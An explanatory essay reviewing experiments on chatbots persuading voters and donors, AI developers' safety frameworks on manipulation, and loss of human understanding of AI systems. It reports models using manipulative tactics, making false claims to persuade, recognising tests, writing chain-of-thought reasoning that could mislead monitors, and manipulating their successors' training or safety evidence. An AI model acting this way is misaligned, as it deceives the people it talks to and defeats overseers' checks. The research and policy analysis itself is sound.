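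Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections. They assigned people at random to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the person's own views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

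A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. However, an advertisement takes much less of a voter's time and doesn't require a reply.

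The 3.9-point shift is a change in how warmly participants rated a candidate, not the percentage who changed their vote. Lin and colleagues also asked whom participants would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the opponent's.

| Election | Candidate | Rise in share intending to vote for the candidate | 95% interval |
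|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures exaggerate the effect of one chatbot, because the opponent's chatbot was moving voters in the opposite direction. The Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it. The answers also record only how people intended to vote, and the American analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance. Still, a two-point shift would be enough to decide a close election if it reached most voters and lasted until they voted.

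The chatbots influenced a candidate's supporters as well as opponents. In the United States, talking to a chatbot that favoured their candidate made Trump supporters 2.6 points more likely to say they would vote, and Harris supporters 2.4 points more likely.

People seem easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less. Lin and colleagues ran a further experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effects reached double digits.

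### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Human campaigners also change minds, so an AI system adds less danger if it is only as persuasive as they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well models and people persuade, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

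The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers and the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much further AI moved people | 95% interval for AI's lead |
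|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

None of the human groups was reliably more persuasive than AI. Among people who had opposed the position they were discussing, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

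The researchers then invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and reply length was much more effective. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

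This suggests that AI's persuasive advantage comes mostly from the volume of what it writes. A chatbot limited to short, slow messages might be no more persuasive than a good human persuader, although a campaign could still run thousands of these chatbots at once. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

The rules may also have slowed the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could. They were also limited to text, without the voice and facial expressions a canvasser can use in person.

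### The donation experiment

People can change an answer on a scale without giving anything up, so in their final experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

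People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. People who talked to the persuasive AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group. The persuasive AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers', a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

Most of AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. People who have just received an unexpected pound may give it away easily, and the result doesn't show how many would agree to a monthly payment from their own bank account.

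The donation result is stronger evidence of changed behaviour than the petition and donation results in Google DeepMind's studies, where the effects were small. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Google DeepMind's participants were choosing whether to support groups they had never heard of, and the control group had also read one-sided arguments.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month.

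The 2026 team waited longer, contacting participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had discussed a political issue. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

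A change of 1.9 points is small, but it is striking that a single 14-minute chat with a stranger still had any effect months later. This persistence also answers the objection that participants in these experiments simply tell researchers what they want to hear, since people would be unlikely to keep that up for so long.

Timing therefore matters a great deal to anyone exploiting the effect. A scammer needs a victim to believe him for only an hour. An election campaign that talks to voters in the spring would lose most of its effect by autumn, but it would keep most of it by talking to them the night before the vote.

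### Persuasion and false claims

The most persuasive approach researchers found was to give people facts, or claims that looked like facts. In the 2025 British experiments, models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. In Canada, Lin and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre with one that had to avoid facts and evidence. The ordinary chatbot raised his vote share by 7.2 points, while the restricted one raised it by only 2.5. The same restriction made no clear difference for Mark Carney.

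The models' claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that produces 25 claims in nine minutes has more chances to make an error than one that produces eight. Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies weren't "more compelling than truth".

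The 2026 experiments support his reading. The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of its claims were false.

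Accurate claims therefore persuade no better than inaccurate ones, at least within a single chat. Readers can't be relied on to filter out a model's mistakes, so responsibility for accuracy falls on whoever builds or runs it. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Vargiu and Nai's warning that models can spread uneven inaccuracies even when instructed to be truthful, because of gaps in their knowledge.

In the 2026 experiments, the most accurate models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A person who talked to an accurate chatbot instead of a misleading human campaigner could end up better informed.

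### Models that persuade other models

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 report, Liu and colleagues tested ten newly released models with a cheaper method, in which one model tries to change another model's opinion. They concluded that current reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are much more persuasive than earlier generations.

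A training method that makes models harder to persuade reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities.

Tests in which one AI model tries to persuade another are useful evidence about AI agents, which increasingly deal with one another. If a supplier's agent persuades a company's purchasing agent to accept a bad contract, the company loses money even though no person was persuaded. These tests are much weaker evidence of danger to humans. A model has no savings or friends and does not get tired, and the training that makes it agreeable may make it give in where a person would not.

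When Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human participants in their experiment with a simulated user played by a model, a second model told to manipulate that user did so with manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses, about twice the rate with real people. Quick simulations like this can help a developer choose which models to examine more closely, but they can't replace experiments with people.

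### Real influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) write that political campaigns and influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and Anthropic's threat report of September 2026.

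The use of AI doesn't tell us how many minds an operation changed. That depends on how many people it contacts, how many of them stay to talk, and how far it moves them. Suppose an operation sends messages to a million voters, 1% have a proper conversation, and 3% of those change their vote. It has gained 300 votes. If it could persuade 20% to talk, it would gain 6,000 without becoming any more persuasive. (All these figures are invented.)

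Experiments measure only the last step, persuasion, because researchers pay people to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so it may matter more for mass influence. Social networks can also block fake accounts before they reach anyone. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems less promising, since earlier research found that it did not make them less persuasive.

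An AI company can see what an account running an influence operation asked its model to write. Unlike an experimenter, it usually can't see who read the result on another company's website, let alone what they believed a week later. A count of posts or fake accounts in a threat report is therefore evidence of effort, and even a count of views doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Google DeepMind's studies tested a model that manipulates people directly, so they don't show how well AI-written material works when human campaigners spread it. The 7-point effect of short texts in the British experiments suggests that such material could influence people who read it to the end, but many people would scroll past it in an ordinary social media feed.

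### What the designs cannot show

Nearly every result here comes from one short conversation. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening for a year has a different relationship with it, and may trust it more. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of any effect lasted to the next month, the effect after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, levelling off just below 17. The experiments here can't show whether effects would build up this way, or whether people would grow bored with the app and stop listening, or grow so attached to it that every conversation has a larger effect than the last.

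Participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, a voter may talk to both candidates' chatbots, and the effects could largely cancel out. That would not happen if only one side could afford the best model, or if the model's developer refused to let it argue for the other side.

Participants in Google DeepMind's study could not leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. This restriction was especially artificial because it also stopped them from looking up what the model told them. Some people would never check, but someone about to invest their savings might well do so, or ask a relative.

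The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and many in the 2026 experiments took part several times. AI's lead over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, which suggests that it does not depend much on age or politics. This result is weaker evidence about people who would close the chat window at once, so the experiments probably overstate the effect on the general public. They might still understate it for someone who is lonely, frightened or ill.

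The effect may also depend on whether people know that the chatbot is meant to persuade them. Participants in the election experiments knew this, as Nature Asia notes. A real operation would hide it, and voters who don't know may be less wary.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured persuasion was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from other persuasion. The political experiments mostly tested models instructed to provide information, which looks like honest persuasion, but a reader has little chance to weigh 37 claims, some of them false, in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have left people fewer opportunities to think of objections.

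A better experiment could give one group a chatbot that makes only claims verified by fact-checkers, at a pace the reader chooses, and give another group the usual chatbot with neither restriction. If both chatbots changed people's beliefs equally, most of the effect would probably come from legitimate argument. If the restricted chatbot changed them much less, the difference would be a first estimate of how much AI persuasion depends on false claims and a rushed pace.

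## Whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks

AI models can change what people believe, but a developer could accept all the evidence for this and still leave manipulation out of its safety framework. OpenAI listed persuasion as a severe risk in 2023, removed it in 2025 and addressed it again in a 2026 document for regulators.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, had four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace at almost no cost. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes work, such as holding a long conversation on a doorstep or producing a polished podcast.

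| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | An opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person | Campaigns, biased journalists and scammers gain a large, cheap workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
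| Critical | Nothing human: the model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets and interference with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. A High score for persuasion would therefore have prevented a model's release.

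OpenAI didn't explain how to recognise a country-wide change agent. The models that beat elite debaters in 2026 have probably passed the Medium threshold, since they persuade better than a typical person. It is harder to say whether they have reached the High threshold, because a national campaigner's influence depends on reach as well as skill.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) assigned it to the company's other policies, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems came close to posing them, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman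 and Kahn, 2025).

Google did the opposite five months later, when the third version of its framework, published on 22 September 2025, introduced its exploratory threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists the two earlier versions, from May 2024 and February 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the threshold as a product of Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

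The European Code of Practice, which lists manipulation, came out about ten weeks before Google's announcement, and drafts had circulated earlier, so regulation may also have played a part. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample for an imaginary developer, drew mainly on the third draft and grouped harmful manipulation with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. However, Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament thought the draft current in April 2025 was too weak, because it made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

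In its first framework, in February 2025, Microsoft set thresholds only for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It added manipulation a year later, in an update that followed the European Code and new laws in California and New York. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its governance framework but set no tiers for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not cover persuasion.

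### The case for leaving it out

OpenAI has never published a full argument for excluding persuasion, but its documents suggest one:

1. A framework that can stop a company from releasing a model should track only risks that are severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible.
2. The harms of manipulation don't meet that description.
3. Usage rules and monitoring after release deal with those harms better.

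Companies have good reasons to be selective about which risks they treat as severe, because they have a limited number of safety researchers and a vague threshold could delay useful models without preventing any disaster. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that persuasion is difficult to test before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also be beneficial. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, an ability a developer wouldn't want to suppress.

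OpenAI explained the exclusion of persuasion by referring to its definition of severe harm, but didn't say which of its criteria persuasion failed. Thezvi concluded that the only technical ground for excluding it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI also requires a risk to be new. This is a poor reason to exclude persuasion, because the company originally worried that models would make strong persuasion almost free.

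OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe didn't change much between the two versions either. The 2023 version defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "many" with "thousands". A model that could control nation-states would surely have posed a catastrophic risk under either definition.

### A two-point shift among ten million people

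Suppose a country of ten million voters holds a referendum on whether the government should appoint all election officials. Someone has secretly set up a popular AI assistant to favour the change. Every voter asks it for advice, and it raises each person's agreement by two points on a 100-point scale. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Without the assistant, 4.9 million people would have voted for the change and 5.1 million against it. How much a two-point shift affects the result depends on how many opponents were almost undecided.

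| Opponents who switch | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.95 million | 5.05 million | The change fails |
| 300,000 | 5.2 million | 4.8 million | The change passes |

If 300,000 people switch, the assistant has changed how a country runs its elections without causing any deaths or economic loss. The Preparedness Framework measures severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so by that measure the harm is zero, and it would still be zero if the assistant had moved everyone by 20 points.

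The lower figures in OpenAI's governance framework don't solve this problem, because they also cover only deaths and money, and ten million conversations aren't a single incident. OpenAI could still treat the referendum as a severe harm, since its definition isn't limited to those figures, but it would have to decide without a number.

A change in belief does sometimes cause deaths. Suppose a two-point shift against a vaccine leads one person in 100 to refuse it, and one in 1,000 of those who refuse dies as a result. Among ten million people, that makes 100,000 refusals and 100 deaths, a twentieth of 2,000, which is the smallest number that "thousands" could reasonably mean. The deaths would happen in different hospitals over several years, so nobody would record them as one incident. The ten million people would have to lose an average of $20,000 each for the economic damage to reach $200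 billion.

Averages can also hide serious harm. The same two-point average could mean that 500,000 people moved 40 points while everyone else didn't move. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments.

A supporter of OpenAI's approach could answer that the referendum should score zero, because newspapers and politicians shift opinion all the time and a company that treated one result as a disaster would be taking sides. This is a good objection to counting votes as harm, but it doesn't excuse the secret instructions, which would be wrong whichever side they favoured. A company could test for hidden steering without deciding how people ought to vote.

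### Slow harms and irreversible ones

A gradual harm still meets OpenAI's criteria if nobody could feasibly put it right afterwards. In the referendum example, the government could use its new power to appoint officials who make the next election less fair, which would make the change harder to reverse.

thezvi accepts that a framework can leave out harms that society is able to fix once they start. He doubts that persuasion will stay in that group, because people might not want to undo the harm if a model had persuaded them that nothing was wrong. After a cyberattack, a hospital's staff know that they need help. Someone who has come to trust a manipulative model may defend it. A sufficiently persuasive model might even convince its testers that it wasn't dangerous.

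The experiments partly support OpenAI here, because most of the measured effect of a conversation disappears within months. Small shifts in belief therefore won't add up over the years unless something renews them, as daily use of an assistant might. But a belief that fades can still do permanent damage if the person has already voted or sent money to a scammer.

No experiment has found a model that can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, so thezvi's worst case remains speculative. That is a reason not to halt development now, but a weak reason to have no threshold for manipulation. OpenAI wrote its first Critical threshold for cyberattacks in 2023, when its models were far from meeting it. In September 2026, it announced that Astra had met a revised version of that threshold.

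The old thresholds may have needed the rewrite that OpenAI had begun by then, but the company could compare Astra with them. A persuasion threshold would require little beyond testing while models were far below it.

### How good the tests have to be

OpenAI requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". That requirement was a reasonable ground for objecting to a persuasion threshold in April 2025, but testing has improved since then. When Google introduced its threshold in September 2025, a representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*) that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) now measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

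Developers still can't determine from these tests which score would indicate a risk of disaster, because the harm also depends on how many people talk to the model. OpenAI can therefore fairly say that the tests measure persuasive skill better than they measure the potential for severe harm.

But the same is true of some hazards that OpenAI does track. In biology, written tests poorly predict whether a novice will succeed in a laboratory, yet OpenAI uses tests as approximate signs of danger. It also tracks AI self-improvement, which it describes as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" with "hard-to-predict" consequences. If OpenAI can set a threshold for research ability when it can't predict the consequences, it could do the same for persuasion.

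OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to its Research Categories, a less demanding option that can include capabilities nobody can yet measure rigorously, but it didn't. It did move nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

Leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories is the hardest part of OpenAI's decision to defend. The weakness of the tests might justify removing the old four-level scale, but the Research Categories exist to solve that problem. To exclude persuasion, OpenAI would need to think it had little potential to cause severe harm, which is very different from the company's warning about nation-states 16 months earlier.

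### Monitoring after release

Manipulation depends heavily on who uses a model and why. A charity and a scammer might ask for almost the same letter, and a tester who sees only the letter can't tell which of them asked for it. Microsoft notes that risks from persuasion often arise from particular deployments and interactions. After release, a company can look for patterns that no earlier test would show, such as 300 new accounts all asking for messages against the same candidate.

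OpenAI also argues that many of these problems need society-wide solutions. The company helps run C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. These measures could help someone recognise a fake photograph, but they would do much less to help someone who knows they are talking to an AI realise that it is steering them.

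However, monitoring can work alongside a threshold. OpenAI lists monitoring among the possible safeguards for the hazards it tracks. When a model reaches the High threshold for biology, for example, OpenAI must assess before release whether its safeguards are good enough, and it may rely on monitoring to catch malicious users in time. A persuasion threshold could work the same way, determining when monitoring became compulsory and how effective it had to be.

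OpenAI has published no threshold at which it must act on persuasion and no commitment about what it would do, so it decides for itself how much monitoring to do. Andrew Maynard, in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, accepts that the company's work on persuasion is real but calls it discretionary. OpenAI also keeps no public record of how its approach changes, so outsiders might never find out if it halved the team that investigates influence operations.

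A threshold can also make a company spend more. When Astra neared the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. OpenAI might have added the monitoring anyway, but a formal threshold makes the expense easier to justify internally.

A company can rewrite its own thresholds, as OpenAI did in 2025. But anyone could compare the two dated documents and see that OpenAI had removed persuasion.

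### Google's reasons for modest security

Google DeepMind agrees with part of OpenAI's case. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm from other dangerous capabilities, and it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses these points to argue against very expensive protection for a manipulative model's weights, but it keeps its threshold for manipulation. This is a better use of the argument, because slow harm gives people time to respond only if someone is watching for it.

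Google recommends the same level of protection for manipulation, 2+, as for weapons and cyberattacks, so the protection isn't especially weak. The GovAI commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the move to this level as an improvement. Google's reasons for the level differ, however. It considers some weapons threats very hard to defend against but doubts that the attackers who would gain most from a model could steal one. For manipulation, it relies on society's defences without naming any. Removing fake accounts might be one, though labels on AI messages probably aren't.

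Another weakness of Level 2+ is that its extra measures don't target state attackers, even though foreign governments are among the most obvious users of a model that can sway elections. Google discusses theft by states when it explains its cyber recommendation but doesn't mention it for manipulation.

Stronger security against model theft might not achieve much, though, because even a small open model can be persuasive with extra training. A government could build its own chatbot instead of stealing Google's. This argument for modest security will no longer hold if future models manipulate people far better than any model available to download.

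### Orphan risks

Maynard uses OpenAI's treatment of persuasion to explain why companies attend to some dangers and neglect others. He uses the term "orphan risk" for a risk that may matter a great deal to society but falls outside companies' systems for managing risk. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. His term "safety differential" refers to the gap between the risks a company chooses and those that regulators choose for it.

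OpenAI's two frameworks are a clear example of this gap. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely between April 2025 and May 2026, and he credits regulators with its return. The law wasn't the only thing that changed, because evidence that AI can persuade people also grew during that time. But if that evidence had convinced OpenAI, the company could have restored persuasion to its own framework as well. Google is a less clear example, because it added manipulation to its voluntary framework, although only after the European Code was published.

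Maynard identifies four filters that decide which risks survive in the documents companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is good evidence that it filtered out risks it couldn't measure well. It expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet it demoted both, largely because, it said, it couldn't study nuclear weapons properly. It is hard to see a commercial motive for that decision. But measurability can't explain everything, because nuclear weapons became a Research Category and persuasion didn't.

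Severity may explain that difference. A nuclear attack would obviously meet a threshold based on deaths, while the harm in the referendum example would never count toward it. This contrast best supports Maynard's point that the exclusion follows from how companies define risk.

Manipulation is also hard to audit, which probably counts against including it among the severe risks. An auditor can check whether a model refuses 500 questions about making a pathogen. To check whether it manipulates people, the auditor would first have to decide which appeals to emotion were unfair, and another auditor might disagree about half of them.

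There is less evidence that companies left out persuasion thresholds to stay competitive. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in his comments to Goldman and Kahn whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. But programming and AI research skills are also extremely valuable, and OpenAI kept its thresholds for cyberattacks and self-improvement. A persuasion threshold might still hurt a company commercially if it forced developers to make chatbots less warm or engaging. That is plausible, but we can't tell from public frameworks why companies made their decisions.

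The four filters also overlap. For example, a harm that nobody can measure is hard to audit, and its severity is easy to doubt. With four explanations available, almost any omission will fit at least one. The account would be more convincing if it predicted which listed risk a company would drop next.

Maynard's paper is a preprint, reworked from an earlier version that he produced with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic is one of the four companies he compares, so readers have some reason to check his conclusions about it. His account of how OpenAI has treated persuasion over time agrees with the company's own dated documents.

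As a remedy, Maynard proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value. In the referendum example, voters value their ability to choose their laws without someone secretly steering them, and they would have lost some of it even though nobody died. The definition is very broad, because almost every product threatens something that someone values, so a company would still need a minimum threshold for severe risks. For manipulation, the threshold could be the number of people a model could covertly steer in a single election. A regulator would be a better choice to set that number than a company whose product the campaigns want to use.

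## What losing human understanding means

People have lost understanding of an AI system, or of something it made, when they know too little about it to predict, check or correct it. At an electricity company that let a model rewrite and extend its grid software, an engineer can predict the program if she can say what it will do when a power station fails. She can check it if she can tell whether its decision was right, and correct it if she can change it so it decides better next time.

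People can have some of these abilities without others. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, since anyone who could would play just as well, but a child who knows the rules can check that the moves are legal and see who won. Checking probably matters most, because people who can't tell good results from bad ones don't know when to make a correction and can't learn from experience to make better predictions.

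### A drug that nobody could explain

Aspirin went on sale in 1899. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. If understanding a drug means knowing its mechanism, doctors prescribed aspirin for 72 years without understanding it.

Doctors who didn't know how aspirin worked could still do most of what the definition requires. They could predict that a normal dose would ease most headaches and upset some stomachs. They could check by asking the patient, and correct a bad result by lowering the dose or stopping the drug. Aspirin was therefore not a case of lost understanding, which seems right. By the same reasoning, not knowing how an AI model works inside isn't enough to count as lost understanding.

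The checking was sometimes very slow. Children had been taking aspirin for decades before studies around 1980 linked its use during recovery from flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. Researchers didn't need to understand the mechanism to find the link or warn parents.

Doctors also had advantages that AI developers lack. The tablet tested in a trial was the same as the one sold, and it couldn't recognise the trial and behave better, as a model might. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Developers also replace their models every few months, before anyone has observed one for long. A patient knows whether her head still hurts, but someone who relies on a model's legal advice may not discover a mistake for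 years.

### The model's inner workings

Developers train a language model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of weights to improve the model's outputs. No engineer writes the rules the model ends up following. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay opposing the current race to build human-level general AI, describes AI as "grown rather than designed". When a model gives a wrong answer, its developer can't look up a faulty line of code and fix it.

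The developer mainly loses the ability to predict what the model will do in untried situations. It can't read this from the weights, so it tests a sample of situations and hopes the rest are similar. Faults also become harder to correct, because more training may remove a fault or only stop it from appearing in the tests. Checking the model's output is affected least. A bilingual reader, for example, can judge a translation without knowing how the model produced it.

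Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Anthropic plans to make this work a meaningful part of its assessments of how its models tend to behave.

### The reasoning it writes out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer's safety staff can read this text or screen it with automatic monitors, which partly makes up for not being able to read the model's weights. If a model that runs the grid writes that it is cutting power to a smelter because a transmission line is near its limit, an engineer can check the meter on that line.

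The check fails if the written reason isn't what led to the decision. Perhaps the model was following a pattern in last year's data, and the overloaded line was only a plausible explanation. The engineer looks at the meter, finds the line near its limit and approves the decision, unaware that it came from a pattern that will cause trouble next winter. A model could also write its reasoning to mislead the monitor, or in a shorthand that nobody can follow. The shorthand would be obvious, but a false explanation can read as well as a true one, so the monitor may not notice that it can no longer check the model's reasoning.

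People could lose their current ability to read much of models' reasoning, though they have never fully understood the weights. Developers might cause this loss by accident, for instance by rewarding a model in training for reasoning that looks harmless.

### What it makes

The people who review and maintain a model's work may not understand that work. How much this matters depends on the kind of work, because some work is much easier to check than to understand.

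| Product | How people can check it | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | A proof-checking program verifies every step | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Software | Tests and expert review | Failures under rare conditions, and well-hidden flaws |
| A design for an aircraft part | Building a prototype and putting it under stress | Wear that appears only after many years |
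| A successor model | Tests of its behaviour, and reading its reasoning | Anything it does only outside the tests |

When people don't understand code that a model wrote, reviewers lose some of their ability to check it, and maintainers lose much of their ability to correct it. Programmers who inherit old code already face this problem, but they can sometimes ask its author. Engineers can also ask a model to explain its code, but the explanation is useful only to the extent that they can verify it.

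A successor model is especially hard to check because its inner workings are as obscure as those of the model that helped build it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems used inside AI companies could have "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed". They could also manipulate the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

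### The institutions that depend on it

An institution can lose its understanding even if experts elsewhere keep theirs. Suppose an electricity company once had 40 engineers who could balance the grid by hand, but after ten years of automatic operation, 35 have retired and the other five are badly out of practice. The company can still detect failures, because everyone notices a blackout. It has mainly lost the ability to correct them, because nobody can take over while the automatic system is down.

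Keep The Future Human warns of "near total intellectual dependence", in which human understanding declines as people rely on AI they can't fully comprehend. In its hypothetical example, a chief executive's AI aides give good advice so consistently that her job becomes little more than clicking "yes, go ahead". This is an advocate's prediction, not a measurement. People have long depended on machines that few of them understand. Most airline passengers couldn't repair a jet engine, and they don't need to because mechanics can, but the danger would be greater if the mechanics lost that knowledge too.

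Outsiders may lack understanding simply because a company keeps secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators confidential data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Publishing that evidence would end the secrecy but would not settle what the evidence means. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

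### An old gap and a widening one

In the 1990s, banks used neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Nobody could say what each weight contributed, but any clerk could quickly check a reading. This gap in understanding has existed as long as neural networks have, and for a long time it did little harm. A newer concern is that models may produce more than people can check.

Suppose the grid company's model writes 1,000 lines of code a week and its engineers can review 1,000. Two years later, better tools let the engineers review 2,000 lines a week, but the model writes 10,000. The engineers now understand twice as much new code each week, but the share they review has fallen from all of it to a fifth, and no person reads the other 8,000 lines. Evidence that people are learning more about AI therefore doesn't show that the gap is closing. The gap could also widen if half of the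 reviewers left, even with no change in the model.

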